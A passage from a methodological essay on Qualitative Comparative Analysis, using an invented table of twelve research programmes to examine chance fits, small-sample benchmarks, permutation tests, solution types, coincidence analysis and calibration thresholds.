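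Six per cent is just above the usual 5 per cent limit, and even that figure assumes the researcher considered only these four conditions. If she had already tried and discarded another four, spread over the programmes in a similar way, the chance of finding a short perfect formula in at least one of the two sets of conditions would be nearer 12 per cent.

The invented table is easy to fit by chance because its programmes are so varied. If the twelve programmes had filled only four rows, three to a row, all three in each row would have needed the same outcome, and only 6 of the 924 ways of dealing out the outcomes would have fitted perfectly. If they had filled twelve rows, all 924 would have fitted. Advocates like variety because it leaves fewer empty rows to guess about, but with so few cases it also leaves fewer programmes in the same row to compare, and those comparisons could expose a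 lucky result.

### How many conditions twelve cases can carry

Crisp-set QCA assumes that a badly chosen set of conditions will produce contradictory rows and low consistency. Marx and Dusa (2011) tested this assumption in *Crisp-Set Qualitative Comparative Analysis (csQCA), Contradictions and Consistency Benchmarks for Model Specification*, and their 90 per cent benchmark allows three conditions for twelve cases. Treating each condition and the outcome as a separate coin toss for every case shows why.

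| Conditions | Possible rows | Random twelve-case tables with no contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2% |
| 4 | 16 | 13% |
| 5 | 32 | 36% |
| 6 | 64 | 60% |

With three conditions, twelve random cases share eight truth-table rows, and at least two cases in the same row will almost always have different outcomes. With six conditions, most cases are alone in their row, so they cannot contradict another case. Crisp-set QCA can therefore distinguish real data from random data to some extent, as long as the researcher uses few conditions.

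The figure for four conditions is 13 per cent, well below the 45 per cent for the invented table. The difference arises because the invented programmes fill eleven of the sixteen rows, while twelve cases with random conditions fill between eight and nine on average. A benchmark based on average random data is therefore too lenient for a table as varied as this one.

Other guidance is looser still. *The use of Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA) to address causality*, a review of public health research, warns that each added condition makes both one-case combinations and spurious solutions with high consistency more likely. Its rule of thumb is that, with up to 50 cases, credibility may suffer badly beyond six to eight conditions. With only twelve cases, six conditions would be far too many, since three in five random tables would fit perfectly. *QCA for field research* (2025) even allows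 fewer than ten cases, if researchers make some changes to how they apply the method.

*Case-to-Condition Ratios in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* argues that a simple benchmark is unlikely to help, because the right number of cases depends partly on the goals and circumstances of the research. That is reasonable, but anyone who uses the formula to make a prediction still needs to know how easily chance could have produced it.

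### Filters and what they cost

Defenders of QCA replied to Lieberson that researchers can already screen out random patterns. They can require each truth-table row to reach a consistency threshold, often 0.85, before it counts as a success, and to contain a minimum number of cases, usually two or three.

The consistency threshold is useless for most of the invented table because ten of the eleven filled rows contain only one programme. A row with one programme has a consistency of either 0 or 1, so a single lucky success passes any threshold.

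A minimum number of cases per row works better. Gibson and Vann generated random data sets with 10 to 60 cases and one to six yes-or-no conditions. They varied both filters and counted any formula QCA returned as a spurious result. (They describe 2.5 million runs, although the degrees of freedom in their regression imply about 876,000.) Raising the minimum by one case cut the odds of a spurious result by 51 per cent. Using the conservative solution instead of the parsimonious one cut the odds by 56 per cent. But each extra case in the data set raised the odds by about 3 per cent, presumably because more rows then reached the minimum.

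In the same analysis, each added condition lowered the odds of a spurious result by about 13 per cent, which seems to contradict Marx and Dusa. The drop results from how Gibson and Vann defined a spurious result and from the minimum number of cases they required per row, which ranged from one to six. Extra conditions divide the same cases among more rows, so fewer rows reach the minimum and QCA more often returns nothing, which can't count as a spurious result.

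When they allowed the effects to depend on one another, more conditions generally went with *more* spurious results, and a high minimum number of cases per row helped most when there were many conditions. In their fitted equation, with twelve cases, half of them successes, a consistency threshold of 1 and a parsimonious solution, each added condition raises the odds of a spurious result by roughly a sixth if a row needs only one case, but lowers them by roughly a sixth if it needs two. Both sets of simulations show that extra conditions are a danger for a researcher who accepts rows with one case.

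Gibson and Vann's criterion is crude because a formula that covers one success counts the same as a formula that covers them all. The invented table fails the criterion if a row needs only one programme to be included in the analysis. Whichever six programmes succeed, at least four of them are each the only programme in their row, so QCA always returns a formula.

Gibson and Vann tried their method on Florida's 67 counties, 19 of which had held at least one rally by the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement. With five conditions, a consistency threshold of 0.85 and a minimum of one case per row, QCA returned three paths, each with perfect consistency. Together they covered 47 per cent of the counties with rallies. QCA also returned a formula for 94 per cent of random data sets of the same shape. When Gibson and Vann required three cases per row and a consistency of 0.9, one path remained,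 covering 32 per cent of the rally counties, and the figure for random data fell to 6 per cent. They describe that path as significant at the 1 per cent level, but in their final check it just missed significance at the 5 per cent level.

With 67 counties, a researcher can lose some rows and still have a usable analysis. Requiring two cases per row in the invented table leaves only one row, 1010, which contains cases 2 and 6. The conservative solution becomes `L*~M*C*~D`, which covers a third of the successes. All six failures were alone in their rows, so they are dropped too. The algorithm can then count every other row as a success, and the parsimonious solution becomes that every programme succeeds.

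Putting two programmes in each of the sixteen rows would take at least 32 programmes. Even with three conditions, which give eight rows, it would take sixteen.

### Testing a path by reshuffling the outcomes

Braumoeller's remedy is a permutation test. The researcher keeps the conditions fixed, shuffles the outcomes among the cases many times, and counts how often a path does at least as well as it did in the real data. For the invented table, counting all 924 possible arrangements of the outcomes gives exact probabilities. Every programme on both paths succeeded in the real data. All four on `L*C` succeed in 28 arrangements (3 per cent), and all three on `M*D` succeed in 84 (9 per cent). Befani's coin-toss test gave 12.5 per cent for four cases because it counts agreement in either direction and doesn't fix the number of successes. Tested separately, `L*C` passes at the 5 per cent level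 and `M*D` fails.

But the researcher didn't set out to test `L*C`. She would have reported any other combination with a perfect record, so a fair test has to allow for all the ones she might have found. In 143 of the 924 deals, at least one condition or combination is shared by four or more programmes, all of which succeed. A result at least as impressive as `L*C` therefore turns up by luck about 15 per cent of the time.

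Braumoeller's method corrects for such multiple tests. He used it to re-examine a study of why some Arab Spring protest movements succeeded, and concluded that even very strong QCA results may plausibly be due to chance.

A strict test is more likely to miss real paths because it has less power, the statistical term for a test's chance of detecting a real effect. In the invented table, a path with three programmes can't pass at the 5 per cent level even if all of them succeed, so `M*D` would fail the test even if it always led to adoption. A path with four programmes can pass only if all four succeed, since one failure raises the chance figure from 3 to 27 per cent. If such a path really led to adoption four times in five, all four programmes would succeed only about 41 per cent of the time, so the test would miss this useful path more often than not.

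Rohlfing (2018), in *Power and False Negatives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, developed a way to estimate power for truth tables. In his simulations, power ranged from 0 to 1, depending on the number of cases and on how far the real relationship differed from chance. He then examined 63 truth-table analyses and found that about half had low power even under the most favourable assumptions. When power is low, a researcher may wrongly exclude a row from the shortening step and so interpret an invalid solution.

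Rohlfing recommends calculating the required number of cases before starting the analysis. This is good advice for researchers who can still add cases, but with a fixed population of twelve programmes, the calculation can only show which paths contain too few cases to test.

### One wrong entry

Hug also worries that some entries in the table may be wrong. If a claim allows no exceptions, a single wrong entry can lead researchers to reject it. His examples include a study of trade union membership by Ebbinghaus and Visser (1999), in which Italy did not fit the explanation. They suspected measurement error, among other causes, but did not consider it for the countries that did fit.

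The invented table could easily lead to the same lopsidedness. A wrong outcome for case 2 or case 6 would create a contradiction and prompt a second look, but each of the other ten programmes is alone in its row, so a wrong outcome there would create no contradiction and the solution would still have perfect scores.

Suppose a developer had quietly adopted the method of case 10, the cheap outside programme, but the researcher had recorded the case as a failure. Correcting that entry changes the parsimonious solution to `C + M*D`, which means that cheap methods succeed wherever the team works. The original table would then have misled an outside manager into thinking that cutting costs would make no difference, and she could not have detected the error from the scores.

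Adding cases may help, but each extra case is another chance to make a mistake. Critics who simulate data from a known causal law call this a double bind. Their data sets have four yes-or-no conditions and an outcome, as in the invented table, but contain between 20 and 300 cases. With 20 correct cases, one false case and a consistency threshold of 0.75, about 30 per cent of the causal claims in the parsimonious solutions were wrong. With three false cases, about 60 per cent were wrong. At a threshold of 1, a single false case among 300 made 38 per cent of the claims wrong.

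Even without errors, QCA was unlikely to recover the whole law from fewer than 70 cases. It typically needed more than 300 when some combinations were much more common than others, as they usually are in real data. The scoring was also generous, because only the best solution counted when QCA offered several.

These error rates depend on how one counts false claims. Baumgartner and Falk (2024), in *Quantifying the quality of configurational causal models*, criticise the measure of correctness used to calculate them, so the exact percentages are open to dispute. The need for more cases doesn't rest on that measure alone, since the simulations separately assessed how much of the true law QCA recovered. Twelve cases is fewer than in the smallest data set the simulations used.

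### Whether knowing the cases is an answer

Ragin and some other advocates reject such simulations on principle. They argue that QCA depends on knowledge of the cases, and that random numbers don't describe real cases. Rohlfing (2015), in *Why simulations are appropriate for evaluating Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, thinks this defence implies more than its advocates intend. If researchers knew their cases well enough to remove every irrelevant condition beforehand, they would do so by comparing cases that differ in one condition and share an outcome, which is the comparison the truth-table algorithm makes.

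Rohlfing's example is an imaginary table about why political parties change their positions. It has three conditions, but only a shift in the median voter's views matters. Comparing the cases two at a time eliminates the other two conditions, and so does the algorithm. Rohlfing concludes that if case knowledge were good enough to rule out the irrelevant conditions, there would be no reason to run the algorithm. A researcher who does need the algorithm is exposed to the errors that the simulations measure. He adds that rerunning an analysis with a different consistency threshold to see whether the result holds is already a small simulation.

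The argument refutes the claim that simulations are irrelevant, but it assumes that case knowledge rules out either every spurious condition or none. Interviews might rule out one and leave two others in place. The 45 per cent figure for the invented table would then be too high for a careful researcher, but nobody could say by how much without further evidence. Advocates could gather that evidence by adding a randomly assigned condition to the table and checking whether people who know the cases reject it.

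### The reply that random data are harmless

Lusine Mkrtchyan and Alrik Thiem, methodologists at the University of Lucerne, think the worry is misplaced. In *A Phantom Menace*, they argue that a purely random process could produce a data set identical to any produced by a real causal structure. It follows that returning a formula from random data is not a defect in QCA, because it has to return the same formula for the same table wherever the table came from.

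This is logically correct, and it applies to every method that uses only the table, including regression. One of the 924 deals is identical to the invented table, and no algorithm could distinguish that deal from a real pattern. If Lieberson's test is supposed to show that QCA should recognise random data from the table alone, no method could meet that standard.

This doesn't mean researchers can ignore chance. A fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row, but anyone who saw it happen would suspect that the coin had two heads, because a two-headed coin makes that result far more probable.

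If the four conditions determine adoption by some law without exceptions, cases 2 and 6 must agree and a perfect fit is certain. If adoption is pure luck, a perfect fit has a probability of 5/11, so finding one multiplies the odds in favour of a law by only 2.2. If the researcher had fixed `L*C + M*D` in advance, the same fit would multiply the odds in favour of that formula over luck by 924. Random data can't show which explanation is true of a particular table, but they provide the probabilities needed to compare them.

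Mkrtchyan and Thiem also claim that Marx and Dusa's limits force QCA into causal errors instead of preventing them. The invented table shows how this could happen. Suppose the true law is `L*C + M*D`, and a researcher with twelve programmes keeps to the limit of three conditions. Whichever condition she drops, at least one row becomes contradictory.

If she drops outside demand, cases 4 and 9 share a row with one success and one failure. With a consistency threshold of 0.75, she treats that row as a failure, and QCA returns `L*C + M*C`. All eight rows contain cases, so the result doesn't depend on guesses about empty rows. Consistency is perfect and coverage is 5/6. But the second path is wrong because it explains case 5's success by a metric and a cheap method, when the causes were the metric and outside demand. An outside manager who relied on it would cut running costs when she should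 be looking for customers.

If all four conditions matter, the limit can therefore cause the kind of error it was meant to prevent. But if outside demand were irrelevant and only happened to separate cases 4 and 9, dropping it would remove a false cause from the formula. The researcher doesn't know which is true, because she is running the analysis to find out. With three conditions, the contradictory row at least shows her that something is missing, whereas the table with four conditions fits perfectly whether or not demand matters.

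## The reformers' view that only conditions that make a difference should be reported

When a formula's fit doesn't show whether a condition matters, researchers need a rule for deciding whether to include it. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner and Alrik Thiem defend a strict rule, under which a condition counts as a cause only if the rest of its path is no longer sufficient without it. On their view, researchers can read a formula causally only if it has no removable parts, and the parsimonious solution comes closest to meeting this requirement among QCA's solutions.

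Ragin and Schneider defend the longer solutions, usually the intermediate one, as does Adrian Dusa, who wrote the main QCA package for R. They worry that the parsimonious solution is short because it relies on guesses about combinations that nobody has seen.

### Sufficient combinations with idle parts

Baumgartner (2021), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis and robust sufficiency*, gives the example of a city with two power stations. The city has electricity if the hydroelectric plant is running and its power line is intact, or if the nuclear plant is running and its line is intact. The combination "hydroelectric plant running, its line intact, nuclear plant shut down" is sufficient, because the city has electricity whenever it occurs. But shutting down the nuclear plant does not help supply electricity, and the other two conditions are sufficient without it.

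The conservative solution for the invented programmes includes conditions that make no difference. Without `~D`, the path `L*C*~D` covers cases 1, 2, 3 and 6, which all succeeded. Without `~L`, the path `~L*M*D` covers cases 3, 4 and 5, which also succeeded. Both conditions in the parsimonious path `L*C` make a difference, since neither is sufficient alone.

The best evidence that a condition makes a difference comes from comparing programmes that differ only in that condition. The invented table contains five such comparisons.

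| Condition | Succeeded with it | Failed without it |
|---|---|---|
| L, inside team | cases 2 and 6 | case 10 |
| M, public metric | case 4 | case 11 |
| C, cheap method | cases 2 and 6 | case 7 |
| C, cheap method | case 1 | case 12 |
| D, outside demand | case 4 | case 9 |

None of the five comparisons involves an empty row, which is the reformers' best answer to the charge that they are guessing. But the comparisons assume that nothing else relevant differed between the programmes. Baumgartner and Ambühl make this a formal requirement in *Causal Modeling with Multi-Value and Fuzzy-Set Coincidence Analysis*. Any cause that affects the outcome without going through the listed conditions must stay constant across all the cases. They concede that this requirement is strong and hard to justify outside experiments. It would fail, for example, if a single executive adopted a method because they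 happened to hear a talk.

For Baumgartner and Ambühl, a condition that appears in a formula made a difference in at least one setting. Conditions left out may still matter, but the data contain no evidence that they do. The formulas `C + M*D` and `L*C + M*D` therefore do not contradict each other, because every causal claim in the shorter one is also in the longer one.

### Guesses about combinations nobody has seen

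A manager who reads `L*C` as advice will conclude that any cheap method from an inside team gets adopted, which the five comparisons don't establish. If a programme with the combination in the empty row 1011 failed, `~D` would make a difference, because the lack of demand would distinguish the successes in row 1010 from the new failure.

With twelve programmes, there will always be many rows like this. The table below assumes the best case, in which every programme has a different combination.

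| Conditions | Possible rows | Fewest empty rows | Ways the empty rows could turn out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 20 | about 1 million |
| 6 | 64 | 52 | about 4.5 quadrillion |

The invented programmes leave five rows empty, so their table can be completed in 32 ways. The two parsimonious paths hold without exception only if rows 1011 and 1101 would both succeed, which is true in 8 of the 32. The probability that both would succeed isn't necessarily one in four, because a researcher may have good reason to expect it. But that reason has to come from outside the table, and defenders of the intermediate solution want her to state it.

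Baumgartner agrees that the two camps want different things from a formula. The reformers want a list of true causes, even if a path on that list doesn't always lead to the outcome, while the other camp wants combinations that reliably lead to it, even if some of the conditions are irrelevant. Someone choosing a strategy for a research programme may well care more about reliability. For example, if every cheap inside programme without outside demand succeeded, a manager can copy them without knowing whether the lack of demand helped.

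### Removing one programme at a time

We can delete each programme in turn and repeat the analysis to see how much the parsimonious solution depends on individual programmes. The last column compares the new formula's prediction with the deleted programme's actual outcome.

| Programme removed | Parsimonious solution | Right about the removed programme? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 12 | `L*C + M*D` | yes |
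| 10 | `C + M*D` | no |
| 11 | `L*C + D` | no |
| 9 | `L*C + M*D` or `L*C + ~L*M` | only the first |
| 4 | `L*C + M*D`, `L*C + M*C` or `L*C + C*D` | only the first |

Deleting a failure can change the formula because it can leave a row empty. Case 10 was cheap and failed, so while it is in the table the algorithm can't treat cheapness alone as sufficient. Without case 10, row 0010 is empty, and the algorithm may count that row as a success because doing so shortens the formula. No cheap programme then counts as a failure, and L drops out of the path. Leaving case 10 out therefore has the same effect as wrongly recording it as a success.

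The comparisons in the earlier table explain which failures matter. Case 10 is the only failure that shows an inside team making a difference, case 11 is the only one that shows this for a metric, and case 9 is the only one for outside demand. Two failures, cases 7 and 12, show cheapness making a difference, so if either were removed, the other would still show it.

Case 4 matters because it is the only success that can't be explained without the path `M*D`. Without case 4, `L*C` covers every remaining success except case 5. That programme had a metric, a cheap method and outside demand, and any two of the three will explain its success.

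Deleting a single programme therefore changes the answer in four cases out of twelve. The conservative solution doesn't use the failures, but it is just as sensitive, because deleting case 1, 3, 4 or 5 changes it. But it never predicts success for a combination that isn't in the data, so at worst it leaves the deleted programme uncovered, whereas `C + M*D` wrongly predicts that case 10 succeeded.

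Whether that prediction is an error depends on how one reads the formula. Suppose `L*C + M*D` is the true law. By the reformers' standard, `C + M*D` is then incomplete but correct, since cheapness does matter and so does a metric combined with demand. `L*C + D` is also incomplete but correct, and in both ties one of the formulas is correct, so all twelve reduced tables pass. But the manager of a cheap outside programme with no metric and no customers would read `C` as a sign that her programme will succeed, and hers is the combination that failed in case 10. The reformers are right that the formula doesn't guarantee her success. They would need to say so prominently, because readers would easily take a condition listed as sufficient to be a guarantee.

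### Ruling out the worst guesses

Schneider and Wagemann's enhanced standard analysis is a partial remedy. *Realists and Idealists in QCA*, which defends the method, says its sole purpose is to avoid "untenable assumptions". Under this method, a researcher who claims that a condition is necessary for success may not count an empty row without that condition as a success. The rule also covers claims that at least one of two conditions is necessary.

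The rule works surprisingly well on the invented table. With case 10 deleted, every success still had an inside team or a public metric. If the researcher claims that programmes need at least one of the two, she can no longer count row 0010 as a success, because it has neither. Cheapness alone is then no longer sufficient, and the formula is again `L*C + M*D`. The same claim also corrects the formula when case 11 is missing.

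Claims of necessity are easy to make when there are only six successes. Four of the six either-or pairs hold for all of them: L or M, L or D, M or C, and C or D. The researcher has to decide which of these are meaningful. Thiem criticised the procedure in *Standards of Good Practice and the Methodology of Necessary Conditions* (2015) and again in 2017. *Realists and Idealists in QCA* answers that QCA researchers have developed criteria for meaningful claims of necessity. Here, "an inside team or a metric" might meet such criteria if both are ways for a developer to notice that a method works. That explanation is plausible, but a researcher could probably find one for "a metric or a cheap method" too.

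### Building the formula from the bottom up

In 2009, Baumgartner introduced coincidence analysis, an alternative to QCA designed to produce only formulas in which every part makes a difference. In its current form, it starts from single conditions and adds more only when necessary, whereas QCA starts from whole combinations and removes conditions. Coincidence analysis handles the invented table as follows when perfect consistency and coverage are required.

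1. It tests each condition, present or absent, to see whether it is sufficient alone. None of the eight is.
2. It tests all 24 pairs. Five are sufficient: `L*C`, `L*D`, `M*C`, `M*D` and `C*D`.
3. It tests longer combinations, skipping any that contain one of those five pairs, because the extra condition would be idle. All the others occur in a failed programme.
4. It checks whether any of the five pairs covers all six successes. None does, as `L*C` covers only four and the others fewer.
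5. It joins the pairs with "or", two at a time. Of the ten ways to do this, only `L*C + M*D` covers every success.
6. It tries longer formulas that don't already contain that one, and finds none that covers every success.

The procedure produces the same result as QCA's parsimonious solution without treating any empty row as a success. Its defenders see this as an important advantage. The predictions are the same, however, because the formula still covers the same two empty rows.

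The two methods differ when several formulas fit. QCA software normally keeps those with the fewest paths, while coincidence analysis keeps every formula from which nothing can be removed. Without case 7, QCA still gives only `L*C + M*D`, but coincidence analysis also reports the longer `L*~M + M*C + M*D`, which fits equally well. Baumgartner and Ambühl take such a list to mean that the true structure has one of these forms. With twelve programmes, the fuller list is an advantage, but the researcher still has to use outside knowledge to choose from it.

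The two methods also differ when the data contain exceptions. QCA applies its consistency threshold to rows of the truth table, and often sets no minimum for coverage. Coincidence analysis applies its thresholds to the finished paths and formula, and returns nothing if it can't meet them. Baumgartner and Ambühl show the effect on an artificial data set with 27 cases and three conditions, here called P, Q and R, using a threshold of 0.75.

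| Combination | Successes / cases | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| `P*Q*R` | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| `P*Q` | 8/11 | 0.73 |
| `P` | 15/20 | 0.75 |

QCA works downwards from `P*Q*R`. Removing R lowers consistency below the threshold, so QCA keeps R without testing whether removing both Q and R would bring consistency back up, which it would. Its solution is `P*~Q*~R + P*Q*R`, which covers two-thirds of the successes. Coincidence analysis starts by testing P alone, which meets the threshold and covers all the successes, and stops there.

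Finally, coincidence analysis can cover more than one outcome at a time, so it can find chains of causes. If a public metric tended to attract outside demand, and demand then led to adoption, QCA would need a separate analysis for each step.

### How often the solutions are right

Baumgartner and Thiem argue in *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested* that checking whether a method finds the true causes requires artificial data, because nobody knows the true causes behind most real data. Baumgartner and Ambühl ran 48 kinds of test, each on 30 to 50 randomly drawn causal structures with three or four relevant conditions. They damaged the data by adding an irrelevant condition, leaving out a relevant one, removing at least half the possible combinations, and introducing exceptions, both separately and together.

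Neither QCA nor coincidence analysis made a mistake when the data had no exceptions and included every relevant condition, even with half the combinations missing. This supports the reformers' claim that missing combinations alone don't put false causes in the parsimonious solution. When the data were damaged in several ways at once, coincidence analysis was correct more often than QCA.

Part of that lead comes from the scoring. A method passed if one of its tied formulas was correct or if it returned no formula. Returning no formula was the main reason for the lead on badly damaged data in which conditions could take more than two values. This is often sensible, but it might leave a researcher with twelve programmes without a result. In a few tests that left out a relevant condition but had no exceptions, QCA gave a single formula more often and was about as accurate.

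In the dispute over solution types, Dusa had defined the aim of QCA as finding combinations of conditions that guarantee the outcome, and had argued that the intermediate solution does this best. In his 2021 simulation study, Baumgartner replies that no small set of conditions guarantees an outcome in social life. Economic models, for example, forecast growth for 2020, but then the pandemic hit. Baumgartner proposes a weaker standard, under which a combination is "robustly sufficient" if the outcome always follows when nothing outside the study interferes. Such a combination is minimal if no part of it is robustly sufficient by itself. In the power station example, "hydroelectric plant running, line intact, nuclear plant shut down" is robustly sufficient but not minimal.

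He drew 1,000 causal structures with up to five relevant conditions and generated 15,000 data sets from them, each with 26 to 130 cases. Between 6 and 50 per cent of the possible combinations were missing, and most data sets also contained errors. He then counted how many paths in each solution met the two standards. The table gives his results for yes-or-no data.

| Solution | Robustly sufficient, all data sets | Robustly sufficient and minimal, error-free data only |
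|---|---|---|
| Successful truth-table rows, not shortened | 88% | 0% |
| Conservative | 83% | 28% |
| Intermediate | between 63% and 83% | 58–60% |
| Parsimonious | 63% | 75% |

A researcher should therefore report the conservative solution, or leave the rows unshortened, to get a reliable recipe, and report the parsimonious solution to get a recipe without conditions that make no difference. The intermediate solution did not come first on either measure, even when Baumgartner gave it perfectly accurate expectations about each condition. Dusa's test had favoured it, but he used a single causal structure and error-free data.

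The parsimonious solution depends heavily on clean data. When the yes-or-no data contained any errors, only 20 per cent of its paths were both robustly sufficient and minimal. In the worst conditions, with half the combinations missing and errors in 15 per cent of cases, only 7 per cent were.

Twelve programmes would be hard to fit into this range, because the smallest data set had more than twice as many cases. The invented table is missing 31 per cent of its combinations, slightly more than Baumgartner's middle level of 28 per cent. Twelve programmes scored on five conditions would be missing at least 62 per cent, more than at any level he tested. He also introduced errors at random, but in practice they may be mostly in one direction, for example if developers rarely announce that they have dropped a method.

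Defenders of the intermediate solution can still reject Baumgartner's definition of success. One reviewer objected that counting the share of good paths favours solutions with few paths. Baumgartner answers that a solution with more paths also has more chances to include a good one. His answer is fair but incomplete, because the measure doesn't penalise a solution for missing a path, which might matter a good deal to a funder.

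### Better measures of fit

Consistency is calculated only from the cases on a path, so it can be high simply because nearly every case in the study succeeded. The reformers have only recently begun to correct this weakness. De Souter (2024), in *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods*, gives the example of an invented company in which 200 of 211 employees are motivated. A path said to lead to motivation covers 110 employees, of whom 100 are motivated. Its consistency is therefore high, at 0.91, but 95 per cent of the whole workforce is motivated.

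De Souter's remedy is to also measure "contrapositive consistency", the share of cases without the outcome that are off the path. Only 1 of the 11 unmotivated employees is off the path, so the score is 0.09. If the company had another 99 unmotivated employees off the path, ordinary consistency would stay at 0.91, but contrapositive consistency would rise to 0.91. She also proposes a matching measure for coverage.

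The two new tests were checked in 50,000 simulated trials with samples of 100 cases, later adjusted so that 60 to 90 per cent were successes. Formulas that passed both tests were correct far more often than those that failed one. But few formulas passed both, and many correct ones failed. In *New sufficiency and necessity measures for model building with Coincidence Analysis* (2025), De Souter and Baumgartner therefore combine the old and new measures with suitable weights and use them while building the formula instead of afterwards. They report that overall model quality on yes-or-no data rose by more than 20 per cent.

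Swiatczak and Baumgartner, in *Data Imbalances in Coincidence Analysis* (2024), found that even extreme imbalance does no harm by itself, but can substantially impair coincidence analysis when combinations of conditions are missing or the data contain errors. Imbalanced data are therefore a particular hazard for small studies, since a table of twelve programmes and four conditions, for example, always has missing combinations.

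The new measures can't strengthen the invented result. No failed programme lies on `L*C` or `M*D`, so both paths already score 1 on ordinary and contrapositive consistency. The measures would be more useful if developers had adopted ten of the twelve methods, because a path chosen at random would then have an expected consistency of 0.83. De Souter advises setting the threshold slightly above the overall share of successes. But a path with four programmes can't score between 0.75 and 1, so in a study this small her advice would mean accepting only paths with no exceptions.

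## How thresholds change the answer in crisp and fuzzy sets

Each 1 and 0 in the invented table depends on how researchers define terms such as "cheap" or "adopted". Two researchers who agree on every fact about a programme can still score it differently, and with only twelve programmes, one different score may change the formula.

### What counts as adopted

Calibration is the step that turns evidence into set membership. Rutten (2025), in *A Handout for Getting Calibration Right*, argues that the researcher has to decide what it means to be a case of something before deciding how to recognise one. In his example, a poor household might be one that can't make ends meet, and an income below the minimum wage might be a workable sign of that. The sign can mislead, since a household on £1,700 a month may fall short in London while one on £1,400 manages in Blackpool.

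"Adopted" raises the same difficulty. It could mean that a developer tested a method and published the results, used it in one released model, or used it in every new model. All three meanings are reasonable, and further evidence about the programmes would not show which is correct. The researcher has to choose the meaning that suits her question and then look for evidence of it.

Setting the threshold at the mean or median doesn't settle what should count as cheap. If a researcher called a method cheap when it cost less than the median, half the programmes would have cheap methods whatever the costs were, and adding another programme could change a method from cheap to expensive. Rutten rejects means and medians for this reason, and so do Schneider and Wagemann (2012) in *Sets, set membership, and calibration*. They prefer standards from outside the data, such as the minimum wage in Rutten's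 example.

A gap in the data is a weaker but sometimes useful guide to where the threshold should go. Schneider and Wagemann praise Patrick Emmenegger's study of job security in nineteen countries. Emmenegger needed to separate countries with many institutional veto points from the rest, and he drew the line between 5.05 and 6.75 on his index because no country scored in that range. Rutten accepts this approach for small studies but warns that a gap may only mean that cases are missing. That warning matters less if the twelve programmes are the whole population, but a gap in running costs still wouldn't justify calling the methods below it "cheap".

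Much of the evidence about research programmes would come from documents and interviews, which have no numerical scale. For such evidence, the article *Anchored Calibration* recommends setting out the concepts in a framework and attaching real evidence to each level before scoring the cases. A reader can then check a score against the evidence for that level.

### Two changes to the invented table

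Suppose "adopted" originally meant that a developer used the method in a released model. A developer had also tested the method of case 9 and published the results, but never used it, and none of the other failed programmes got that far. If publication counts as adoption, case 9 becomes a success and the parsimonious solution becomes

`L*C + ~L*M`

The first path is unchanged. The second now covers programmes that are outside a developer and have a public metric, whether or not anyone demands the method. Consistency and coverage are both still 1, so neither score shows that the question has changed.

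Under the original formula, the manager of an expensive method with a public metric should find outside demand, but under the new one she should work outside a developer, whether or not there is demand. This change comes from a single comparison, between cases 9 and 12. Both are expensive, with a metric and no demand, but case 9 is outside a developer and now counts as a success, while case 12 is inside one and still counts as a failure. Perhaps developers publish their tests of outsiders' methods but don't disclose their own teams' work. In that case `~L` would reflect publication habits, and leaving the developer would do nothing to get her method used.

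The second change is a stricter standard for cheapness, which case 6 no longer meets. Case 6 then has the same profile as case 7 (an inside team and nothing else), but case 6 succeeded and case 7 failed, so their row is contradictory. The row's consistency is 0.5, below the usual threshold of 0.75, so it counts as a failure. The solution is still `L*C + M*D`, but it no longer covers case 6, and its coverage falls to 5/6. The path `L*C` now rests on three programmes instead of four, and the chance that every programme on it would succeed by luck alone rises from 3 to 9 per cent.

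| Meaning of "adopted" | Original standard for "cheap" | Stricter standard for "cheap" |
|---|---|---|
| Used in a released model | `L*C + M*D`, coverage 6/6 | `L*C + M*D`, coverage 5/6 |
| Used, or results published | `L*C + ~L*M`, coverage 7/7 | `L*C + ~L*M`, coverage 6/7 |

`L*C` appears in all four versions, so a researcher could report it with more confidence than either of the other paths.

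Changing one entry at a time shows which columns matter most. The table has sixty entries, twelve for the outcome and twelve for each condition. The counts below treat contradictory rows as failures and include changes that create a tie between formulas.

| Column | Entries that alter the parsimonious solution when changed |
|---|---|
| Adopted | 12 of 12 |
| D, outside demand | 6 of 12 |
| L, inside team | 4 of 12 |
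| M, public metric | 4 of 12 |
| C, cheap method | 4 of 12 |

The original formula fits perfectly, so every change to an outcome alters it. A programme recoded as a success lies on neither path, and one recoded as a failure lies on at least one. Changes to the conditions alter the formula less often, and 30 of the 48 make no difference. Moving a real cut-off would recode only borderline programmes, but the counts are a reason to settle the meaning of "adopted" before anything else.

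### From a cut-off to a degree of membership

Fuzzy sets seem to avoid this problem, since a borderline programme can have a borderline score. Schneider and Wagemann use baldness as an illustration. If someone pulls out a man's hair one strand at a time, no single strand makes him bald, yet a man with three hairs plainly differs from a man with a full head of hair. Knowing the exact number of hairs doesn't settle when he becomes bald, because the word "bald" has no sharp boundary.

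A fuzzy score is a degree of membership, not a probability. Ragin suggests in *Fuzzy Sets* that beer has a membership of about 0.05 in the set of deadly poisons. Millions of people drink beer, but few would drink a liquid that had a 5 per cent chance of killing them.

Ragin's "direct method" converts numerical evidence, such as income or staff numbers, into a score using three anchors. The researcher chooses a value for full membership, one for full non-membership, and a crossover between them, where a case is as much in the set as out of it. The method first converts each value to log odds, with −3 at full non-membership, 0 at the crossover, and 3 at full membership.

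Above the crossover:

log odds = 3 × (value − crossover) ÷ (full membership − crossover)

Below the crossover:

log odds = 3 × (value − crossover) ÷ (crossover − full non-membership)

A second formula turns the log odds into a score between 0 and 1, with *e* standing for the mathematical constant 2.718:

membership = e^(log odds) ÷ (1 + e^(log odds))

The outer anchors come out at about 0.05 and 0.95, because the formula never quite reaches 0 or 1.

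A researcher who wants a condition for large teams might decide that 5 staff is clearly not large, 60 clearly is, and 20 is the crossover. A team of 30 then has log odds of 3 × 10 ÷ 40 = 0.75, which gives a membership of 0.68. If a colleague puts the crossover at 35 instead, the log odds become 3 × (−5) ÷ 30 = −0.5, and the membership falls to 0.38. The same team moves from the half of the truth table for large teams to the half for small ones.

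Ragin shows a similar reversal in real data. Turkey, with a national income of $2,980 per person in his figures, scores 0.08 in the set of developed countries and 0.57 in the set of "at least moderately developed" ones. He presents this as a strength, because the two sets mean different things and ought to have different members. That defence is fair when the label changes along with the anchors, but the two researchers above used the same label, "large team", and disagreed only about where it starts.

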